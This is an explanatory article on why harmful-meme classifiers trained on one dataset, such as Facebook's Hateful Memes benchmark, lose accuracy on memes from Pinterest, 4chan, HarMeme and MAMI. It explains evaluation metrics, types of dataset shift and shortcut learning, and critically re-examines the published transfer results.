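# Why classifiers of harmful memes lose accuracy on new platforms, communities and periods, and what this means for content moderation

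## What a meme classifier does and how its accuracy is measured

A meme is an image, usually with text on it, that people copy, alter and repost. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their race, religion or sex, and large platforms carry too many images for moderators to look at each one. Researchers and companies therefore train classifiers, which are models that give each meme a score or a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". These classifiers tend to do well on memes from the same collection as their training examples and much worse on memes from another platform, community or period. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on memes about Covid-19 and the US election. It scored 0.80 out of 1 on other memes from the same collection and 0.40 on a collection built around misogyny.

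Labels vary between datasets. A hateful meme attacks a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic group, and a misogynous meme attacks women. "Harmful" is a wider label that also covers harm to individuals or institutions.

### Why the image and the text have to go together

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Facebook's benchmark for hateful memes, illustrates why memes are hard to classify with the sentence "love the way you smell today". The sentence is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk. Neither the sentence nor the skunk is offensive alone, so a filter that checks only text, or only images, lets the meme through.

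The benchmark tests for this with benign confounders, which are copies of a hateful meme with only the image or only the text changed so that they are no longer hateful. A model that scores only the words must give the skunk meme and the rose meme the same score, so it gets one of them wrong.

Classifying some memes also requires knowledge of the world. For example, the benchmark's definition of hate exempts attacks on terrorist organisations but covers memes that equate such an organisation with an ethnic group. People find these judgements hard too, and trained annotators matched the benchmark's final labels on 84.7 percent of the test memes.

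### From picture to decision

A working system usually starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the text in the image. Benchmarks can supply this text, but platforms must extract it, and any OCR errors end up in the classifier's input. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested a text-only classifier on the same Facebook memes with both kinds of text. Its F1, a score lowered by both missed harmful memes and false alarms, was 0.41 with the supplied text and 0.32 with OCR output.

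Next, one neural network (an encoder) turns the text into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the image. Inputs with similar content get similar lists. The system then has to combine the two, and there are several ways to do it:

- Late fusion runs a text classifier and an image classifier separately and averages their scores. It handles the skunk badly, because neither score is high.
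- Middle, or intermediate, fusion combines the two lists of numbers and trains a further network on the result.
- Early fusion feeds words and pieces of the image into one network, which can relate each word to each object at every layer.

A classifier outputs a number, typically between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a decision. For example, Aggarwal and colleagues counted a text as hateful when the Perspective API, an online toxicity scorer, rated it above 50 percent. A lower threshold catches more hateful memes but also flags more harmless ones, so the number of errors a classifier makes depends on the threshold chosen.

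### Counting the errors

Take 100 memes, 20 of them hateful, and a classifier that flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 15 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 20 |
| Not hateful | 10 (false positives, FP) | 70 (true negatives, TN) | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful memes that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

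- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 15 / 25 = 0.60
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 15 / 20 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.78. It is better at revealing a useless classifier than accuracy, which is the share of all memes that get the right label. A classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 80 percent on these 100 memes, but its F1 for hateful memes is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.44. A macro-F1 in the 0.40s can therefore mean that a classifier has learned nothing useful.

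AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a threshold. It is the chance that a random hateful meme gets a higher score than a random harmless one:

AUROC = P(score of a hateful meme > score of a harmless meme), with ties counting half.

The 20 hateful and 80 harmless memes above form 1,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 means the classifier gives the hateful meme the higher score in 1,360 of them. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

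A classifier can have a reasonable AUROC but do poorly on the threshold-based scores. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, tested LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, on harmful memes about Covid-19. Its AUROC was 0.71 and its accuracy 48.6 percent, slightly worse than a coin toss. The model could rank the memes moderately well, so much of the problem was probably a badly placed threshold. A better threshold can fix that, whereas a fall in AUROC means that the ranking itself has got worse. Precision, unlike AUROC, also drops as hateful memes become rarer, even if the classifier treats each meme exactly as before.

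### Three generations of model

The fusion models of 2019 extended BERT, a language model, to pictures. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) used an object detector to pick out regions of the image and fed these, along with the words, into a single Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Training had two main stages. In pre-training, the model learned from about 100,000 captioned photographs to fill in missing words and to tell whether a caption belonged to a picture. In fine-tuning, it was trained further on labelled examples of its task, which for a meme classifier are memes marked as hateful or not. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) followed the same plan with more caption data and additional training tasks, such as reconstructing a hidden part of the image. On Facebook's benchmark, VisualBERT reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.69 for a model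 that used only the text.

The second generation is built on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. For each batch of N pairs, training makes these lists more similar for the N true pairs and less similar for the N² − N false ones. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without any labelled examples from the target dataset. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the description whose numbers are closest to those of the image.

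For memes, researchers more often keep CLIP's encoders fixed and train a small model on their output. The simplest is a linear probe, a single layer of weights. Labelled meme datasets are small, as *MemeCLIP* (2024) notes, and a model with few trainable weights is less likely to memorise them. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) passes the numbers from the image and text encoders through separate trainable layers, multiplies the results element by element, and feeds the products to a shallow network. Training and evaluation took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The model's AUROC on Facebook's benchmark was 0.858, above the 0.827 reported for humans.

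They also noted that memes are poorly suited to this kind of pre-training. A caption usually describes its picture, while the text of a hateful meme often adds meaning that the picture does not show. The extra trainable layers are meant to adjust for this difference.

Vision-language models (VLMs) are the third generation of meme classifiers. *Beyond Hate* (2026) describes the standard set-up. The model converts the image into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, and processes them together with the meme's words and a prompt to classify the content as "Hateful" or "Neutral". It then outputs its answer as text. Users can rely on the prompt alone (zero-shot), add a few labelled memes to it (few-shot), or fine-tune the model.

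Fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy, at least for small open models. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, measured a macro-F1 of 0.60 on Facebook's memes for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with a plain prompt, and 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning. A longer training scheme, in which the model learned a moderation policy and then wrote an explanation before each verdict, raised it to 0.81. Adding four examples to the prompt had little effect in the *Improved Fine-Tuning* experiments, where the AUROC of the related Qwen2-VL-7B went from 0.719 to 0.715. In the same experiments, the best CLIP-based classifier equalled or beat ordinarily fine-tuned VLMs on five of six datasets. These models are small next to the commercial systems of 2026, but the difficulty persists. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the justifications that prompted VLMs write and finds that the models still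 miss irony and context and give too much weight to single keywords.

### What can change between training and use

Almost all the scores above come from in-domain tests, in which researchers set aside part of a dataset, train on the rest and test on the part they kept back. An out-of-domain test uses memes from another dataset, platform, type or period. (A VLM with only a prompt has no meme training set of its own, so for it the distinction blurs.)

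Statisticians use probabilities to describe how the memes a classifier was trained on differ from those it is later used on. If x is the meme as the classifier receives it and y is its correct label, then P(x) is the mix of memes, P(y) is the share that is hateful, and P(y|x) is the probability that a given meme is hateful. The definitions below follow *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023).

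| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y\|x) | A classifier trained on captioned photographs meets screenshots of chats. The rule for calling them hateful is the same. |
| Prevalence | P(y) | P(x\|y), the look of hateful and of harmless memes | Half the training memes are hateful, but only 5 percent of those in a user's feed. |
| Concept | P(y\|x) | Possibly P(x) | An extremist group adopts a harmless cartoon animal as its badge, and the same picture becomes a threat. |

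Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, also changes P(y|x), even when people's judgments of what is hateful stay the same. Suppose a pairing of picture and slogan is four times as common among hateful memes as among harmless ones. In a dataset where half the memes are hateful, a meme with that pairing has a 0.80 probability of being hateful. In a feed where 5 percent are hateful, Bayes' rule gives (4 × 0.05) / (4 × 0.05 + 0.95), or 0.17. A platform that knows the new share of hateful memes can use the same calculation to correct its scores without retraining the classifier.

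Covariate shift takes more work to correct, but the old labels remain valid and new memes can be labelled under the same rule. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) sets out the options, which depend on whether the training data already contain some memes like the new ones. If they do, giving those memes more weight or collecting more of them can help. If chat screenshots, for example, are missing altogether, another 10,000 captioned photographs will do little, and somebody has to label screenshots.

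Training on more data from the old setting cannot correct for concept shift, because the old labels are now wrong. In the extreme case where every label flips, a classifier that was right on 90 percent of memes is now right on 10 percent, and more training on the old labels moves it further from the new rule. Unlabelled memes from the new setting are not enough either. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that estimating how labels depend on inputs requires observing both together.

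The rule for labelling memes can differ from one dataset to another. Facebook's definition of hate permits attacks on famous people that do not concern a protected characteristic. A meme that attacks a politician over Covid-19 can therefore be "not hateful" in one dataset and "harmful" in another, and a classifier that gives it a single yes or no cannot match both labels.

Cai and colleagues also mention giving the model more inputs as a remedy for a changed P(y|x). One post may use a racist image as an attack, and another may show it as evidence while condemning it. If the classifier receives only the image, the correct label seems to change from place to place. If it also receives the posting context (the caption, comments, account, community, place and date), the rule linking inputs to labels may be stable.

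Real moves between platforms mix these shifts, and one cannot always separate them using the data. One can compare the old and new rules only on memes that could occur in both places. A format that did not exist at training time has no old rule to compare with, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined for such formats.

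### Shortcuts

A classifier can also fail because it learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what makes a meme harmful. Kiela and colleagues give the example of the words "black" and "white". If these happen to appear mostly in hateful training memes, a model can score well by flagging memes that contain them, and will then flag a meme about a black cat.

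In-domain tests are a poor way to detect a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, because the held-out memes were collected in the same way as the training memes and contain the same accidental patterns. Benign confounders block some shortcuts but can introduce others. According to Kirk and colleagues, the team that won Facebook's competition exploited a simple statistical bias that came from how the dataset was made.

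Shortcuts also make covariate shift harder to distinguish from concept shift. On a new platform, the rule P(y|x) for the whole meme may be unchanged even though the word "black" is no longer associated with hatefulness. A classifier that relies on that word is affected as if the rule had changed. Training on more memes from the old collection would reinforce this reliance, whereas training on labelled memes from elsewhere, where the word and the label no longer go together, can reduce it.

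## Facebook's benchmark tested on Pinterest and 4chan memes

Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge, released in 2020, became a standard test for hateful-meme classifiers. Annotators composed its memes from stock photographs for the benchmark, so they differ from the memes people post on social media. Researchers have since trained classifiers on this dataset and tested them on memes from Pinterest, a site where people save and sort images, and 4chan, an anonymous message board.

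### How Facebook made its memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that were not in English or that contained slurs, nudity, calls to violence or other banned content, which left about 46,000.

For each of these memes, annotators searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that could replace the original picture without changing the meme's meaning. If they found none, they dropped the meme. Otherwise they used a purpose-built tool to put the original words over the new picture. Other annotators rated the new meme under Facebook's definition of hate, and experts decided the cases where the raters seriously disagreed. Annotators then made benign confounders for the hateful memes where they could. The finished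 dataset has 10,000 memes. Each took annotators 27 minutes on average, or about 4,500 hours in total.

The stock photographs solved a legal problem, because the creators of most memes are unknown, whereas Getty agreed to let researchers redistribute its pictures. Without new pictures, a classifier could also have learned to identify hateful memes by the meme-making program or website they came from. The tool recorded the words of each meme, so researchers got exact text instead of OCR output.

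Of the test memes, 40 percent are confounders, 40 percent are hateful only when the picture and words are combined, 10 percent are hateful in the picture or the words alone, and 10 percent are ordinary harmless memes. As intended, classifiers that look only at the picture did poorly on this mix. One had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

The same choices made the benchmark narrow. Every meme is a picture with a caption over it, and the annotators had removed the slurs. Memes that depend on a particular drawing, such as a cartoon character that an extremist group has adopted, were probably excluded when the annotators replaced the original pictures with images from Getty, because no stock photograph was a suitable substitute for the character. Kiela and colleagues warned that their sample was not necessarily representative.

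### Scores since 2020

The best model in Kiela and colleagues' own tests, a version of VisualBERT, labelled 69.5 percent of the test memes correctly, compared with 84.7 percent for human annotators. Kiela and colleagues then ran a competition at NeurIPS 2020 with a new test set of 2,000 memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, a 2020 paper on one of the entries, explains that some of the new confounders were included because VisualBERT had misclassified them. The winning entry reached an AUROC of 0.845 and an accuracy of 73.2 percent on this harder set.

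Classifiers have nearly caught up with people on the original 1,000 test memes. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5 percent accuracy, which appears to be the highest so far. Xu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL first to explain the training memes using background knowledge from Wikipedia, then to answer only yes or no, and finally on the memes it was least sure about. Training on the labels alone gave 75.6 percent. Many of the remaining errors are on memes that hint at their meaning, such as one with a caption about "vegetable soup" over a picture of people with intellectual disabilities. The comparison leaves out closed commercial models because safety filters may stop them from answering questions about very hateful memes.

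The highest AUROC on Facebook's benchmark appears to be 0.911, which Mei and colleagues obtained by training Qwen2-VL-7B on Facebook's own memes. When they instead trained the model on harmful memes about Covid-19, with the same type of output layer, its AUROC on Facebook's memes was 0.595. Some of that drop may come from the difference between "harmful" and "hateful" labels. Letting the Covid-trained model look up similar labelled Facebook memes raised its AUROC to 0.771.

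### Pinterest memes and misread text

In March 2021, Kirk and colleagues began collecting memes from Pinterest to test how well classifiers trained on Facebook's memes work on memes that people had actually shared. Their final set had 2,840 memes, which they sorted by type using a small classifier built on CLIP. About 77 percent were traditional memes, meaning a picture with a caption, 15 percent were only text, and 7 percent were screenshots, for example of chats. Facebook's dataset contains only traditional memes.

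The lettering differed too. Facebook's captions are always in the same white font with a black edge, whereas Pinterest memes often have their words outside the picture on a plain background. OCR settings that suit one style do badly on the other. Kirk and colleagues compared the output of EasyOCR, a free OCR program, with correct transcripts of Pinterest memes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, EasyOCR scored 0.67 with settings tuned to Pinterest and 0.30 with settings tuned to Facebook.

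A classifier that moves from Facebook's memes to Pinterest therefore has to handle both different memes and worse text. To separate these effects, Kirk and colleagues tested classifiers on 540 Facebook memes with the supplied text, on the same memes with OCR text, and on 540 Pinterest memes with OCR text. In both samples, 37 percent of the memes were labeled hateful. Facebook had released most of the classifiers with its benchmark, and none had been trained on Pinterest memes. The table gives their F1 scores. The last row, calculated here for comparison, is the score for flagging every meme.

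| Classifier | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT (middle fusion) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid (early fusion) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid (image only) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |
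| Flag every meme | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Late Fusion lost about 3 points to OCR errors and another 9 on Pinterest. Text BERT lost 9 points to OCR errors and no more on Pinterest. Late Fusion probably lost fewer points to OCR errors because half of its score comes from the image.

The OCR losses are the more trustworthy result because the first two columns use the same memes and labels, so the difference must come from the text. Scores based on the benchmark's supplied text therefore overstate how well these classifiers would have performed on a platform. The loss is probably smaller for current VLMs, which can read text in images.

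The evidence for a further loss on Pinterest is weaker. Kirk and colleagues write that all three fusion models did worse on Pinterest than on Facebook's memes with OCR text, but in their results MMBT-Grid did slightly better. So did the image-only classifier and both versions of CLIP. Kirk and colleagues attribute CLIP's stability to its large-scale pre-training, which is plausible, though later studies disagree about whether image or text features transfer better.

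F1 is also a poor measure for this comparison. Flagging every meme gives a precision of 0.37, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.54. None of the fusion models reached that score in any of the tests, and zero-shot CLIP only matched it on Pinterest. When classifiers are this weak, F1 depends heavily on how many memes they flag. A program that flags memes at random would go from an F1 of 0.23 to 0.35, as the image-only classifier did, if it flagged 33 percent of them instead of 16 percent. If it flagged 38 percent, it would match Late Fusion's score on Pinterest. Kirk and colleagues do not give AUROCs for these tests, so it is unclear whether Late Fusion became worse at ranking memes or just flagged a different share of them.

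The Pinterest labels came from search keywords. A meme counted as hateful if it turned up in a search for words such as "sexist", "offensive" or "vulgar", or for certain insults aimed at women. It counted as harmless if it turned up in a search for words such as "funny", "wholesome" or "food". Kirk and colleagues checked 50 memes of each kind by hand and agreed with 40 of the hateful labels and 47 of the harmless ones.

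Label errors on this scale could explain much of Late Fusion's drop in F1. If the model flagged 40 percent of hateful memes and 18 percent of harmless ones, its F1 on the Facebook sample would be about 0.47. With the same rates on Pinterest, the wrong labels would lower its measured F1 to about 0.42, accounting for half of the drop. The real flagging rates are unknown, and other rates that fit the Facebook score would give a measured F1 on Pinterest of anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.45.

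The keywords also affected which groups the hateful memes attacked. Pinterest blocks searches for racist memes, so the sample leans towards attacks on women. In Facebook's training data, the most common targets are religion and race, according to Xu and colleagues' counts. This difference could make a classifier do worse on Pinterest even if the formats were identical.

### From Facebook to 4chan

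A test on 4chan memes produced a much clearer failure. In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) trained UNITER on Facebook's memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, 750 of them hateful. The board is known for far-right and misogynistic content, and many hateful memes that later spread to larger platforms originated there. The researchers extracted the memes' text with EasyOCR and corrected it by hand, so misread text is unlikely to explain the failure.

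UNITER had a recall of 0.24 and a precision of 0.54, which means it caught about 180 of the 750 hateful memes and flagged about 150 of the 1,001 harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.78 for a group of VisualBERT models trained and tested on Facebook's memes.

The low AUROC makes this stronger evidence than the Pinterest results, since moving the threshold would not have helped much.

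Some likely reasons lie in how Facebook built its benchmark. UNITER trained on stock photographs and captions without slurs, while the 4chan memes include racist caricatures and recurring comic-strip characters, both of which are covariate shifts. The labelling rule may also have changed. Jennifer and colleagues took their definition of hate from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Unlike Facebook's, it lists age and has no explicit exemption for attacks on groups that spread hate. We cannot tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed, but relabelling the 4chan memes under Facebook's rules would at least isolate the effect of the definition.

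### Whether the 0.99 measures hate detection

Jennifer and colleagues also trained UNITER on 1,997 memes from 4chan and tuned it on 199 more. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on 400 others, with a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.98. Compared with the earlier 0.56, this suggests that 4chan memes are easy to classify for a model trained on them.

The two scores come from different test sets, so the gap between them does not measure exactly how much the change of platform lowered performance. The 0.99 does show that UNITER can handle 4chan's images and text, and that some pattern in them predicts the labels very well, but it is unclear whether that pattern is hate.

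A near-perfect score on a judgement that people find hard suggests that the classifier had an easier way to get the answers. The 4chan memes came without benign confounders, which are meant to block such shortcuts. Jennifer and colleagues noticed that their classifiers tended to label memes containing words such as "Jew" as hateful even when the words were not used hatefully.

A classifier could also succeed by recognising memes it saw in training. Jennifer and colleagues describe the hateful 4chan memes as viral, and viral memes circulate in many near-identical versions. If some versions are in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier only needs to recognise the meme. They do not mention removing near-duplicates or keeping all versions of a meme in the same set. They also do not describe how individual memes got their labels. If whole families of similar images were labelled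 together, recognising the family would be enough.

A stricter test would keep all versions of a meme in the same set, either training or test. An even better one would use memes that first appeared after the training data ended. A score near 0.99 on those memes would be much better evidence that UNITER had learned to recognise hate on 4chan. A large drop would mean that the original 0.99 mostly reflected familiar images, and that the loss in performance from moving from Facebook's memes to 4chan's is smaller than the gap between 0.99 and 0.56.

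### When the source gives away the label

In another experiment, Jennifer and colleagues trained VisualBERT models on 3,442 hateful memes from 4chan and 5,481 harmless ones from Facebook. They wanted to see whether hateful 4chan memes could teach a classifier to spot hate on a mainstream platform. Because every 4chan meme in this training set is hateful and every Facebook meme is harmless, a classifier could get every training label right by telling 4chan's images from the Getty images in Facebook's memes, without learning anything about hate.

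A classifier that had learned only this visual difference between the sources would have rated all of Facebook's memes in the test as harmless, because they are all built on stock photographs. Its AUROC would have been close to 0.5, whereas the models had an AUROC of 0.85 and a recall of 0.80.

The models may not have learned to recognise hate, because the sources also differ in what their memes are about. If the 4chan memes mention Jews, Muslims or Black people more often than Facebook's harmless memes do, a model can learn to flag those topics, which would also catch many of Facebook's hateful memes. Benign confounders limit how well this strategy can work.

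The AUROC of 0.85 is surprisingly high. The file names and counts in the paper indicate that the test set was the one from the 2020 competition, where the winning entry scored about the same. Yet these models had not trained on any hateful Facebook memes, and they beat the VisualBERT models that had, which scored 0.78. The way the models were selected may explain some of this. Jennifer and colleagues tried many versions and combined the 27 that did best on Facebook's validation memes, which include hateful ones. Facebook's labels therefore influenced the result even though they were missing from the training data.

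In a variant of the experiment, the hateful training memes were 2,778 images from 4chan with no text, while the harmless ones were again captioned memes from Facebook. Every training meme with text was therefore harmless. All the memes in the test set have text, yet the models reached an AUROC of 0.81, which is even harder to explain. Jennifer and colleagues conclude that images alone can convey hate about as well as images with text. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the models could use the source, the presence of text and the topic in addition to the hateful content of the images.

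Jennifer and colleagues could have checked directly whether models had learned to recognise a meme's source rather than hate, because their collection included more than a thousand harmless 4chan memes. Models that relied on the source would flag most of these. If harmless 4chan memes and hateful Facebook memes were also added to the training set, models could no longer infer the label from the source.

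## Three meme datasets trained and tested against each other

The failure on 4chan memes could be specific to Facebook's benchmark, with its stock photographs and missing slurs. In a broader test, Aggarwal and colleagues trained classifiers on three meme datasets and tested each classifier on all three. They used VisualBERT, UNITER, and their own model, which joins a text encoder (RoBERTa) to an image encoder (ResNet).

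The three datasets were Facebook's, MAMI and HarMeme. MAMI has 10,000 memes, half of them misogynous. HarMeme has 3,544 memes about Covid-19 and the politics around it, each labelled harmful or harmless. Aggarwal and colleagues renamed the positive label in all three datasets "hateful", but the original labels followed different rules.

### What counts as harm in HarMeme

Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) built HarMeme, the dataset presented in *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, by searching Google Images for phrases such as "Wuhan Virus Memes", "Work From Home Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes". They added memes from public Instagram groups, removed 1,483 duplicates and rejected cartoons, which they thought would be hard for AI systems to analyse. Three annotators rated each meme as very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. If the first two ratings are merged,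 35 percent of the memes count as harmful.

Pramanick and colleagues' definition covers anything that could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society, including by damaging a reputation. One of their examples compares CNN and other news channels to China, implying that the channels censor the news. They count it as harmful but neither hateful nor offensive. Of the 1,249 harmful memes, 582 target individuals, usually famous ones, and only 327 target communities. Facebook's rule permits many of these attacks.

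### Reading the transfer matrix

The table gives VisualBERT's macro-F1. Each row is one trained classifier and each column is one test set.

| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MAMI | 0.39 | **0.85** | 0.51 |
| Facebook | 0.44 | 0.60 | **0.66** |

The bold diagonal holds the in-domain scores. Two simple baselines help in judging the others. A program that flags memes at random, at the rate p at which harmful memes occur in the test set, has a precision and recall of p for harmful memes on average, and so an F1 of p. Its F1 for harmless memes is 1 − p, so its macro-F1 is 0.50 whatever the value of p. A program that calls every meme harmless gets a macro-F1 of 0.39 on HarMeme and 0.33 on the other two test sets, where half the memes are hateful.

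By this standard, most of the out-of-domain scores are no better than guessing. Of the 18 scores across all three models, five are above 0.50, and the highest is VisualBERT's 0.60. On average, the models score 0.29 lower out of domain than in domain.

Aggarwal and colleagues do not report AUROCs, so some of these classifiers may rank memes better than chance but flag far too few.

VisualBERT trained on the Facebook memes scores 0.66 on that dataset and 0.60 on MAMI, a loss of only 0.06 along the Facebook row. In the MAMI column, however, it scores 0.25 lower than the classifier trained on MAMI. The column comparison is more useful to a platform deciding whether to use an existing classifier or label its own memes.

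Along the rows, the classifier trained on Facebook's memes loses the least, 0.14 on average, compared with 0.36 for HarMeme and 0.40 for MAMI. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the Facebook benchmark's mix of topics. That is plausible, especially for MAMI, because Facebook's definition of hate includes attacks on women. But the Facebook classifier also had less to lose, since it scored only 0.16 above guessing on its own dataset, partly because of the benign confounders. Its good result on MAMI is not very robust either, as UNITER scored 0.54 on the same test and the RoBERTa–ResNet model 0.49.

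### How much of the loss comes from the labels

Some of these losses would occur even if the classifiers were perfect. HarMeme's test set has 124 harmful memes and 230 harmless ones. Only 32 of the harmful memes attack a community, the category closest to Facebook's protected groups. A classifier that flagged exactly those 32 would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.26 for harmful memes, and a macro-F1 of 0.62.

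This is roughly the highest score a detector could get if it applied Facebook's rule without error. The true maximum could be higher, because some attacks on individuals concern their race or sex, or lower, because some of HarMeme's communities are political. UNITER's 0.57 is fairly close to this maximum, though well below its in-domain score of 0.79. Relabelling the 124 harmful memes under Facebook's rule would give a better estimate.

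The labels matter even more for the classifier trained on MAMI. If HarMeme contains few misogynous memes, a perfect misogyny detector would flag almost nothing there and score about 0.39, which is what VisualBERT scored. VisualBERT may have correctly found almost no misogyny, but it would get the same score if it flagged very few memes outside its own dataset, misogynous or not.

Something similar could be true of MAMI and Facebook's benchmark. If a fifth of the hateful memes in Facebook's test set attacked women, a perfect misogyny detector would score 0.52 on the whole set, close to VisualBERT's 0.51.

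Differences in labelling explain less of the low score in the other direction, from HarMeme to MAMI. Pramanick and colleagues count all hateful memes as harmful, and their definition of hate includes attacks based on gender. A classifier that had learned their rule should therefore flag MAMI's misogynous memes, though it might also flag other MAMI memes that harm someone. VisualBERT scored 0.40, about the same as flagging a random tenth of the memes. The similar scores in the two directions probably have different causes, although Aggarwal and colleagues see them as a symmetry between unrelated topics. A classifier trained on Covid memes has had little chance to learn what attacks on women look like.

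The classifier trained on HarMeme may also have learned shortcuts. Pramanick and colleagues examined two of VisualBERT's predictions with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In one, VisualBERT had classified a harmless meme as very harmful, and Donald Trump's face was a major reason. Many memes in HarMeme show Trump, and most of those memes are harmful.

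The words follow a similar pattern, with "Trump" and "mask" among the most typical of harmful memes and "home" and "work" typical of harmless ones. These words also appear in the search phrases Pramanick and colleagues used to collect memes, so the collection method probably helped create the shortcuts. Such cues help on other HarMeme memes, where VisualBERT scores 0.80, close to the 0.84 of human experts, but they help little on MAMI.

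The choice of model matters less than the choice of dataset. In-domain, the three models average between 0.75 and 0.77. Out of domain, UNITER averages 0.51, VisualBERT 0.47 and the RoBERTa–ResNet model 0.44. The topics and labels were the same for all three, so these differences come from the models or from chance. They are small compared with the average out-of-domain loss of 0.29. The three models could share a weakness that a better model would not have.

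### The case that text carries over and images do not

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that what little transfers between datasets is in the text. They first compared the meme classifiers with text-only classifiers that had never been trained on memes, including the Perspective API and a BERT model that they trained on about 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets. For the meme classifiers, the table shows the better of the two out-of-domain scores on each test set.

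| Classifier | Input | HarMeme | MAMI | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Image and text | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| UNITER | Image and text | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BERT | Text | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Perspective API | Text | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| BERT | Text and a caption of the image | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The text-only classifiers do about as well as the others, but nearly all the scores are close to 0.50, which is near guessing, so their similarity is little evidence of which input carries useful information. The two scores that stand out, 0.60 and 0.57, belong to models that also receive the image. In the last row, BERT also received a description of the picture written by BLIP, a captioning model. This raised its score on HarMeme by 0.03, so the pictures seem to contain something useful that the text lacks.

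Aggarwal and colleagues then used Shapley values to measure how much the text and the image each contribute to a prediction. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here, the Shapley value of each part of the input is the average change in the model's score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts.

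Suppose a classifier gives the skunk meme a score of 0.9, but gives 0.2 to the sentence alone, 0.1 to the picture alone and 0.1 to a blank input. Adding the sentence raises the score by 0.1 if the input is blank and by 0.8 if the picture is already there. The sentence's Shapley value φ is the average of these two increases, 0.45. Adding the picture raises the score by 0 if the input is blank and by 0.7 if the sentence is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.35.

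Text share = φ(text) / (φ(text) + φ(image)) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56

The picture gets 44 percent of the credit here, even though it has no effect on its own. In a real meme, the parts are the individual words and a similar number of square patches of the image. Testing every combination would take too long, so Aggarwal and colleagues hid random subsets and averaged the results.

On average, text accounted for 83 percent of the contribution to the RoBERTa–ResNet model's score. The other two models, which both transferred better, were not measured this way. The high share shows that this model relies on text, but not that text helps it classify memes correctly in a new dataset. The published formula also sums positive and negative values, so a picture can seem to contribute little when its parts push the score in opposite directions.

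Training the same model with BLIP's captions added to the text cut the text share to 52 percent, putting more weight on the image. Out-of-domain scores hardly changed, and the in-domain score on Facebook's memes fell from 0.62 to 0.49.

Finally, Aggarwal and colleagues created new confounders by taking hateful memes of well-known people and changing either the person, for example replacing Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler, or the text. The RoBERTa–ResNet model trained on Facebook's memes had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the memes with changed text and 0.43 on those with changed images. When trained on HarMeme, it scored 0.45 and 0.42, respectively.

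The model handled the changed images badly. But responding correctly to the swap required knowledge of who Hitler and Anne Frank were, which an image encoder like ResNet may not have learned. The test therefore shows a limitation of this encoder that a model with better knowledge of public figures might not have.

### The case for images

Three other studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. Jennifer and colleagues concluded from their 4chan experiments that images are more useful to a classifier than text. Their evidence is weak because the label of each training meme could be predicted from its source.

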